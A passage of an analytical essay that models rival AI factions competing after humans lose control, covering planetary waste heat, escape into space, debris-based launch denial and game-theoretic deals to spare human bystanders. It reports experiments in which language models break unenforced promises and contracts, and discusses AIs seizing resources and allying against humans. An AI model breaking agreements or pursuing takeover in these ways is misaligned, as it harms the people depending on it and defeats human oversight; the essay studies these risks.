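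The comparison is loose for several reasons. Companies choose when to release models and may hold back better ones, so release dates can understate or overstate a lead. The leader could pull further ahead if its AI sped up its own research, or suddenly lose its lead if someone stole the model. Test scores also don't measure who controls the chips, factories and robots that an industrial race would depend on. And factions might not divide along company lines. Copies of the same model working for different owners could fight on opposite sides of a war, with equal ability and different only in the resources each had seized.

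## How confinement to Earth and the time to escape change the answer

Factions competing on Earth depend on the same air, land and capacity to shed heat as the human bystanders, so one faction's factories can kill people whom another faction is protecting. Away from Earth, factions could build and fight where nobody lives. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long the contest stays on Earth and whether a faction that leaves can keep whatever it seizes.

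### How much heat the Earth can take

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how growing energy use would warm a planet like ours even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. That is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the human-made greenhouse effect. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Energy use would have to grow to about 60 times today's level, or double about six times, before its heat reached 1% of that. Reaching 10% would take slightly more than three further doublings.

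If Q is the industrial heat and S the absorbed sunlight, both per square metre, the warming in their model is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin. This gives 0.7 °C of warming at 1% and 7 °C at 10%. Balbi and Lingam regard such results as underestimates, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for instance, which traps more heat. On a common estimate that includes such feedbacks, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 °C. Industry would then cause about 2 °C of warming at 1% and 19 °C at 10%.

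The table shows how many doublings from today's energy use would lead to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam treat as dangerous.

| Eventual warming | Likely effect | Doublings, simple formula | Doublings, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of global biodiversity | 9 | 7.5 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and many other mammals | 10 | 8.5 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its oceans | 12 | 10 |

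The choice of climate model changes the answer by less than two doublings of energy use. If energy use doubled every year, then within about nine or ten years large areas would be on course to become too hot for people. Once industry's heat reached 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, most of the surface would eventually become unliveable without shelter.

The oceans would slow the warming, which matters if industry grows very fast. If all the heat went into the top 70 metres of the sea, an industry that doubled every year would warm that water by about 5 °C by the time it reached the 10% level. One that doubled every month would warm it by less than half a degree, because it would have released far less heat by then. Land would warm sooner, especially near the factories, but a contest that lasted only months might end before heat killed many people.

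Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. A panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. With perfect panels, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 30% as much extra heat as other sources for the same energy. But even without clouds, panels that were 25% efficient would have to cover an area nearly as large as all the land on Earth to supply power equal to 10% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A non-protector that used solar power to avoid overheating the planet would therefore take the farmland instead.

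### Why one faction's restraint fails

Suppose two equal factions double their industry every year, using power sources that add heat. When their combined heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, the protector stops growing to spare the climate, but its rival continues. The combined heat then takes about 4.2 years to reach 10%, compared with about 3.3 years if both had kept growing. The protector's restraint gives people 11 more months before heat reaches that level, but by that point the protector is a nineteenth of its rival's size.

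With more factions, restraint achieves even less. If one of five equal factions stops growing, the 10% level arrives three and a half months later. Each faction gets the full benefit of its own growth but bears only part of the harm, and a non-protector doesn't care about the harm to people.

A protector could instead try to cool the planet, perhaps by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. If heat from industry equaled 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the protector would have to reflect an extra 1% of that sunlight to cancel it, or 10% if the heat reached 10%. The amount would double each time industry doubled. Crops would eventually get too little light, and a rival that ran on solar power might treat the dimming as an attack.

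Shelters work whatever the rival does, and the heat arrives late enough that building them takes a smaller share of the protector's output. For the first six doublings, heat adds little to what protection requires. By then the protector's own industry is 64 times as large, so shelters that would have taken 10% of its initial output take about 0.16%. The requirements rise steeply over the next three doublings, as people need cooling, then indoor farms, then sealed buildings. A protector that waited for the sixth doubling and then built quickly would fall only slightly behind its rival, but it could wait only if the rival hadn't already taken the farmland, poisoned the air or released a pathogen.

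### What escape changes

Once a faction's industry can grow and defend itself away from Earth, the planet becomes a shrinking share of what the faction owns. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and energy use would have to double about 44 times from today's level to match that. Only about the first nine doublings could happen on Earth before heat made most of it unliveable. A faction that captured a billionth of the Sun's output would have about twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A faction that captured a millionth would lose less than 0.05% of its power by giving up Earth's sunlight entirely.

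The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* therefore places the danger to humanity mostly before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. In the comments, its author noted that an AI might still expand on Earth first and digitise people in the meantime, because it would lose roughly one galaxy for every few years of delay.

Leaving Earth makes the faction safe but not the people it protects. If a protector moves its industry to the asteroids and its rival keeps Earth, the bystanders are in the rival's territory. To keep protecting them, the protector has to hold part of the planet, take people or their brain scans with it, or become strong enough in space to defend Earth from there. The rival may also leave and stop needing Earth, but if it cares nothing for people, it has no reason to clean up or to stop using the factories it already has there.

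### How long escape might take

The best-known calculation of how quickly an automated industry could spread through the solar system is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). In their scenario, robots take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the energy goes into throwing rock into space, and the robots need five years to turn each batch into working collectors. The new collectors power more mining, and Mercury is gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

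Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that such a project was possible, not to predict when anyone would do it. They assumed that the AI and the self-copying machines already existed. Their result depends mostly on the five-year step. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a later forum essay, guesses that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, with work starting between 2035 and 2060. Its author called the range a subjective opinion, based on an unpublished version of the same model that uses asteroids and includes the energy needed to refine materials.

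A commenter on the essay thought it could happen much faster. A colony of a million tonnes would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude to match Mercury's mass, which would take about four years if it doubled every month. This estimate ignores the problem of getting rid of heat. The essay's author replied that robots might turn asteroid rock into collectors within days or weeks, but that a shortage of some material, such as the argon used in thrusters, might slow them. Another reader thought all of this far too optimistic because most of the equipment doesn't exist, and compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory.

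A faction would escape long before it finished a swarm. Suppose it sent a thousandth of its industry into space, where it doubled as fast as industry had on Earth. After ten doublings, the industry in space would be as large as the faction's whole industry was at launch. That would take ten years if industry doubled yearly and ten months if it doubled monthly. Heat would build up on Earth at the same pace, reaching the 10% level about nine doublings from today. Faster industry therefore doesn't by itself help a protector escape before the planet overheats, and starting to build in space early helps more.

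Faster industrial growth doesn't by itself shorten travel times. With current rockets, a journey to the Moon takes about three days, but one to the asteroids takes many months. If a faction's industry doubled every month, its industry on Earth would be 64 times larger by the time machines sent on a six-month flight arrived. Very fast growth could therefore keep most of the contest on Earth, even though a colony would also grow faster after landing.

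Computing might be the first thing to leave Earth. In Forethought's podcast *Will we put data centers in space*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss data centres in orbit, whose main attraction is stronger and nearly constant sunlight. Their economics depend on launch prices falling to around $100 per kilogram. But a faction with its computers in orbit wouldn't have escaped Earth while its chips still came from factories on the ground, and its data centres would be exposed to physical attack.

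#### Whether the contest would already be over

Another commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suspected that one side could win without going to space. The commenter argued that industry has enough room to grow on Earth for accelerating growth to turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The heat limit allows for this, since energy use can grow nearly 600-fold before it reaches the 10% level, and a hundredfold expansion is enough to turn a small gap into a very large one in Forethought's equation for accelerating growth.

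The essay's author answered that a weaker faction could leave early and overtake the leader from space. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought's researchers discussed the similar question of whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. A protector that expected to lose on Earth might try this, but it would have to divert resources from its defences while its rival was strongest.

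### Whether the first to leave could shut others out

A small head start in building a swarm could be very hard to make up. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their initial area after four years of growth. If the first mover had started with $500 million, a rival that began four years later would need $40 billion to match it. But at the growth rates the essay gives, a protector delayed by only 30 days would be between 5% and 9% smaller than the first mover.

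The essay describes other advantages of being first. Collectors closer to the Sun can cast shadows on those behind them, which could start a race towards lower orbits. Secrecy might also help. Thin panels turned edge-on to the Earth would be almost invisible to telescopes there, and a builder could claim to be mining asteroids. The author was only about 20% sure that anyone could keep the work secret, and then only for a short time. Forethought's podcast adds that an early start gives a builder more chances to learn from its mistakes, and that machinery made in space doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

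The first faction to leave Earth could also try to trap everyone else there by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines this possibility. Today, a rocket passing through those orbits has about a one in two million chance of a fatal collision, because it crosses them in minutes. Even after a severe chain reaction of colliding satellites, the estimated rate is about 0.25 collisions per launch, so successful launches would cost at least 28% more. Blocking unshielded rockets might take about a million tonnes of debris in the sizes and orbits most dangerous to them. The smallest pieces soon fall back to Earth, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them, and rivals could add shields to their rockets.

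Debris would also obstruct the faction that released it, unless it had already moved everything it needed. Direct attack may work better. The podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. It also discusses whether the country could use this lead, together with missile interceptors in orbit, to keep rivals out of space. Those rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not to use it, but a non-protector at war might use it.

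### Attack and defence away from Earth

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith said he was struck by how often people confidently told him that defence would be easier than attack in space. One reader who replied to the talk put the chance of this at about 80%, in the sense that whoever reaches some resources first can hold them with little effort. On that view, letting factions that care only about expansion do as they like would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

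The reader supported the figure with a short argument but no calculation. Things in space are far apart and hard to reach, so an occupier can use a small part of its resources for defence, while an attacker has to send much more. The main objection, which the reader also raised, is that the most efficient large structures may be too flimsy, or too slow to dodge an attack. If so, a faction could defend itself only by building less efficiently.

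The argument from distance is much weaker near Earth. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an attacker on Earth sees where a target there was 1.3 seconds ago, and a laser beam takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. In those 2.6 seconds, a spacecraft that accelerates at a hundredth of Earth's gravity can move about 30 centimetres out of the way. At the distance of the asteroids, where the round trip might take 40 minutes, it can move about 280 kilometres. A factory built into rock can't dodge at either distance. The 80% estimate therefore has little bearing on the first bases a protector could reach, which would be near Earth.

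Some weapons could make holding territory pointless. The reader thought it about 40% likely that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The 80% estimate leaves this out because it wouldn't capture resources for anyone. But a rival could threaten to trigger it, and the threat would work best against a faction with people to protect.

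### Hanson's frontier

Even if defence is easy, competition could still select against factions that use any resources for values other than speed. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson describes settlers spreading outward from Earth over a million years. They travel between "oases", such as stars, that contain everything they need. A small seed lands at an oasis, builds industry there and sends out more seeds, most of which are lost on the way. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has about the same machines.

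At the edge of this expansion, only settlers who advance at close to top speed remain. Anyone who stopped to build mansions or study wildlife has fallen behind. The leaders use up each oasis as quickly as they can, whatever state it is left in. Slower settlers find the best places taken and have to invest more in defence, which slows them further. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

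He assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can fight off invaders, though long-range weapons might still destroy it. Easy defence therefore protects whoever arrives first, which favours the fastest settlers. Carlsmith worries about an even more wasteful race, in which factions burn whole galaxies to travel 1% faster.

The people a protector cares about live on Earth, at the centre of the expansion, so it could send out seeds as fast as anyone's and leave part of its industry behind to look after the Earth. Its seeds would then behave much like Shulman's Eudaimonians, who postpone acting on their values until they have arrived. The delay in launching them would matter for nearby targets but hardly at all for distant ones. A probe bound for a galaxy a billion light years away could make up a 30-day delay by flying less than one part in ten billion faster than its rival. A probe bound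 for the nearest star would have to fly about 2% faster, which is impossible if its rival is already travelling at 99% of the speed of light.

Armstrong and Sandberg's launch times also affect how much a one-month lead matters. With a complete swarm and 30-gram replicators, a faction could send probes to every galaxy within range in six hours or less, so a month's lead would let it launch them all before its rival sent any. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would take between 750 and 11,400 years, and a month's lead would make little difference.

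Leaving first is also less valuable while the home economy is growing quickly. Hanson points out that expeditions that leave later, with more wealth and better technology, could overrun anyone who set out early. Leaving first gives a lasting advantage only after growth and invention near Earth have slowed.

### Three cases

If factions can leave Earth soon, a protector spends less time competing while supporting people. But if the first faction to leave can keep what it takes, a protector delayed by a day could lose permanently, because it has no time to catch up. The table compares three cases, assuming that industry doubles every year. In the first two, a faction can leave after three doublings, while in the last it is still on Earth after 12.

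| Case | Size after a 30-day pause | Size if protection takes 10% of the rival's growth rate | Likely result for the protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early escape, easy defence | 94% | 81% | Smaller, but it survives |
| Early escape, winner takes all | 94% | 81% | It leaves one to four months late and may get nothing |
| Long confinement | 94% | 44% | It depends on shelters and on how decisive the contest is |

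If escape comes early and defence is easy, the fourth premise fails, because the protector doesn't have to win on Earth. It only needs enough strength to reach space and hold a base there, and being 6% or even 19% smaller shouldn't prevent that. People are safe if the protector can also keep its part of the Earth. Its rival has less to gain from fighting for the planet when both can expand elsewhere.

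A protector without a lead does worst if the first faction to leave Earth can take everything beyond it. How much the protector loses depends on how reliably the first faction to leave can exclude the other, just as being slightly weaker is more dangerous in a more decisive war. If escape took a few years, the protector would have to choose between people's lives and its chance of leaving first. If escape took only a few months, people might survive on stored food and the protector could help them afterwards, unless its rival used pathogens or kept the Earth after winning.

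Long confinement makes spending a constant share of output far more damaging, and it gives heat time to build up. After 12 doublings, industry would release about 70% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and nobody could live outdoors in most places. Machines would eventually overheat too, so growth would slow and a protector that was behind might begin to catch up. But the factions share a limit on heat, and the larger one could use up most of it before the protector caught up.

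## Whether rivals could agree to spare humans

If two equal factions both pause for 30 days to protect human bystanders, each still has an even chance of winning, and the delay shrinks what the winner gets by about one part in 120 billion. Protecting humans then takes no greater sacrifice than it would for a single dominant AI. But each faction would do better still if only its rival paused.

### What each faction gains by cheating

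Suppose industry doubles every year and the contest is fairly decisive, with an m of 10. A faction that pauses alone for 30 days has a 36% chance of winning, and its rival has 64%. Each faction gets 100 points for winning and 10 points if the bystanders survive. Suppose also that the bystanders survive if both factions protect them, die if neither does, and otherwise survive only if the protector wins. The table shows each faction's expected points, with the first faction's score first.

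| | Second faction protects | Second faction doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First faction protects | 60, 60 | 40, 68 |
| First faction doesn't | 68, 40 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the second faction protects people, the first gets 68 points by cheating and 60 by protecting them too. If the second cheats, the first gets 50 points by cheating too and 40 by protecting people alone. Without an agreement, both factions would therefore let people die, even if both care about them.

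If each faction values people's survival at over 22 points, it no longer gains by cheating a rival that protects people, though it would still stop protecting people if its rival did. Above about 39 points, it protects people whatever its rival does. Both thresholds fall to about three points if m is 1, so in a contest that depends mostly on luck, these two factions would protect people without any agreement.

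### Paying a faction that doesn't care

If the second faction gets no points for people's survival, it expects 50 points whether both factions protect people or neither does, so it has no reason to agree to protect them. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because only the first faction gains from an agreement. The first faction would have to offer the second something in return for taking part.

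How much compensation the second faction would need to agree to a joint pause depends on what the first faction would do without a deal. If the first faction values people's survival at 10 points, it would abandon them. The second faction then gives up almost nothing by agreeing to the pause, so a tiny amount of compensation could be enough. The first faction would offer up to 10 points, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain.

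A faction that values people's survival at 60 points is in a weaker position because it would protect them even without a deal, which already gives its rival a 64% chance of winning. A joint pause would lower that chance to 50%, so the rival will want at least 14 points in return. The protector could provide this by handing over just under 3% of its industry. It would still have only a 36% chance of winning, but people would survive whoever won, and its expected score would rise from 58 to 96. A rival can demand more from a faction that is more firmly committed to protecting people.

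The protector could instead promise to give the rival a share of its gains after the war. It could keep that promise only if it won, which would happen half the time, so it would have to offer 28% of everything it gained. The rival would also have to trust it to keep its promise.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that rational players can use enforceable contracts with side payments to reach any outcome that they all prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. But the players can also reject the contract and carry on as before, so a good deal may exist without anyone agreeing to it.

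### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished between two kinds of harmful competition. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else. An agreement can solve this problem, and he is optimistic that many such agreements will be possible. But some rivals might want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks an agreement can't restrain them, because they want the waste that everyone else is trying to avoid.

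A faction can be indifferent to people without valuing speed for its own sake. If it wants to fill distant galaxies with monuments, a month's delay hardly matters to it, so it should be willing to accept one in a trade. A faction that does value speed for its own sake would lose something it cares about by waiting, and might refuse anything a protector could offer.

Carlsmith's remedy is to constrain such rivals, either by forbidding anyone to create them or by keeping them too weak to be dangerous. The limits might apply to settling space, reproducing, developing technology or building up arms. He finds this frightening. Those in control would have to suppress rivals before they became strong, which reminds him of Cronus, the god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Those in control would also need great foresight, and might become tyrants or stop growth and learning.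 He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of constraint, at least on rivals like these.

Protectors also need enough strength to constrain their rivals. Christiano pointed out that a majority that objects to a ruthless method can stop an unscrupulous minority from using it. With an m of 10, two protectors that each paused for 30 days and then fought together would beat one non-protector that started at the same size as each of them 99.8% of the time. A coalition that began with 55% of all industry would win about 81% of the time if it paused and 88% if it didn't. A coalition that paused would probably lose if it began with less than about 51.4%. A war to enforce restraint could also kill many of the people it was meant to save.

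### Why rational rivals might still fight

War destroys resources, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained why rational parties fight anyway. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's account to AIs and humans in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

If two equal sides fight and the war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40%, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than that. A protector with a 36% chance of winning could expect about 29% from war, and its rival 51%. A settlement could leave the protector with between 29% and 49%, which is far more than it would need to keep everyone alive.

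Such bargains fail mainly because the two sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep the deal. In this example, no division satisfies both sides if each thinks it has more than a 62.5% chance of victory. Fearon noted that each side also has a reason to bluff about its strength. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge each other often, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought a war. AI factions built in similar ways might judge each other better, though they too would have no past wars to learn from.

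Trust is hardest to maintain when power is shifting. Suppose two equal factions agree to split everything evenly, but one is about to become 20% stronger. With an m of 10, its chance of winning a war would rise to 86%, so it could then demand at least 69% of the resources. The other faction, left with at most 31%, would do better to attack at once, while it can still expect 40% from war. Goldstein reports Fearon's argument that bargaining may still prevent war if power shifts gradually. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, and advances in AI could cause them.

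An agreement can also shift power between the parties. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, which was hard to divide because whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. A limit on industrial growth could raise the same problem, because it would hurt a faction that relied on factories more than one that relied on better software.

Protection would also have to outlast the contest. If an indifferent faction won, there might be nobody left to hold it to its promise. The protector that gave up 3% of its industry would then have gained nothing, because it would still have a 36% chance of winning and people would still survive only if it won. The protector would need some way to keep people safe even after losing, such as moving them out of its rival's reach.

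### Catching a cheat in time

Suppose both factions promise to stop growing, but one secretly continues until the other finds out and starts growing again. The table shows the cheater's chance of winning if the factions began as equals and m is 10.

| Doubling time | Caught after 3 days | Caught after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 51% | 64% |
| Four months | 54% | 85% |
| 30 days | 67% | 99.9% |

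Monthly inspections would be a weak safeguard if industry doubled every year, and useless if it doubled every month. Satellites could quickly spot new factories, solar farms and waste heat, but better software and stocks of pathogens would be much easier to hide.

### A line that both sides recognise

Even sides that can't negotiate sometimes limit a war. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. On these figures, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

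Obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, help create that confidence. The strategist Thomas Schelling called them focal points. Such limits work best when they mean the same to both sides. Human armies can spare each other's civilians partly because each side has civilians of its own to lose. Goldstein argues that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing similar to spare or threaten in return.

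A protector would have the same difficulty with a rival that cared about no one. One idea Goldstein takes from the physicist Leo Szilard is to publish a list that matches each human city to one of the AI's computing centres, and to threaten to destroy that centre if the city is destroyed. An indifferent faction would still want to keep its computers. But Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside cities, so a protector that carried out its threat could kill the people it was trying to protect.

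Some protections are easier to define than others. A ban on pathogens is clear, but factions limiting industrial heat would have to choose a number, and 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is no more natural a limit than 2%. They would also have to decide how to share the total.

### Whether AIs could verify each other's promises

AIs might be able to make promises more credible by showing each other their code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One of these programs cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it do cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on proving what the other will do. The program can't be exploited, because it never cooperates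 with an opponent that defects.

A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, loses to the cautious program, which defects against it. An agreement between suspicious factions would therefore be safer if each cooperated only after the other had proved its good faith.

Duclaux and colleagues find that programs cooperate more when they know more about each other. They tested this for the outcomes that rational players could sustain and for populations in which successful programs spread. But even when eight programs could read each other's code in full, one possible equilibrium was for all of them to defect.

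Reading an opponent's code has been difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament where this was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models that exchanged programs came close to equilibria in which neither side could gain by changing its own program.

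A whole faction would be much harder to check than a short program. The faction would have to prove that the code it revealed was the code running in all its data centres, and revealing that code could help a rival find weaknesses.

In his 2024 exchange with Greenblatt, Tyre mentioned a more drastic possibility, that AIs could merge their goals. If two factions handed power to a single AI that pursued a mixture of what each wanted, they would no longer be competing. Even a small concern for people in that mixture might then be enough to spare them, because protecting them would no longer help a rival. However, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could make deals that exclude humans, who may have no way to join the negotiations.

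### Whether AI agents keep agreements now

Experiments suggest that language models often break promises that nobody enforces. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games where each player announces a move and then chooses one in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The researchers had written the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen to make the promises they broke.

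Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues studied longer agreements in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026). In their main game, a supplier delivers meals to a customer over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and no one enforces the contract. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol on 180 ready-made contracts. One of the models' partners was a program that aimed to keep its side of the contract until the model broke its own.

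The researchers told the models only to maximise their own gains. They broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games with this partner, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had received all the goods. It earned about 6% more than a customer program that kept to the contract. A faction close to victory would face a similar temptation, because it would soon need nothing more from its rival.

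Making the contracts easier to keep didn't make the models more reliable. Instructions not to break a contract first, or incentives such as future dealings with the same partner, lowered the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that enforcement helped players in a board game. Players had to pay for each move with coloured chips and could promise to cover some of each other's moves. Six older models broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Contracts that automatically made the payments raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

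On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The stronger player didn't need a deal, much like a faction that doesn't care about bystanders. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's. Without contracts, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than not trading.

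Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation. They had six models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each model to maximise its own points. They then simulated selection by letting the higher-scoring models become more common. In the table, 0% is the result if everyone acts selfishly and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result | Result after selection |
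|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with side payments | 80% | 100% |

Selection removed the more cooperative models when nothing supported cooperation, but favoured cooperation when one of the last three arrangements was in place. This is encouraging for factions that could set up such an arrangement early. But the experimenters' software enforced the contracts, and factions at war would have no court to enforce theirs. Every player in these games also stood to gain from cooperating, unlike a faction that doesn't care whether people live.

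### Whether an agreement would come in time

Greenblatt told Tyre that he was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before industry boiled the oceans and killed everyone. Tyre also expected superintelligent AIs to learn to coordinate eventually, but worried that selection might first remove their slight concern for humans. Another commenter suggested that coordination could make AIs less kind, because without it some might keep a little concern for humans that no one had bothered to remove.

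The results from Tewolde and colleagues support Tyre's point that timing matters, since the same selection had opposite effects with and without support for cooperation. Greenblatt's optimism also concerns a late stage of the damage, because energy use would have to double at least ten times before the planet started to lose its oceans. Factions could take over farmland or release a pathogen long before that, so an agreement that saved the oceans might come too late for most people.

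A limited agreement might be easier to reach in time. If the factions had already built enough industry, they could agree to pause for a month while they moved people into shelters, then resume competing. They would have to watch each other closely only during that month. Afterwards, the agreement would only require them to leave the shelters alone, and an attack on a shelter would be easy to recognise.
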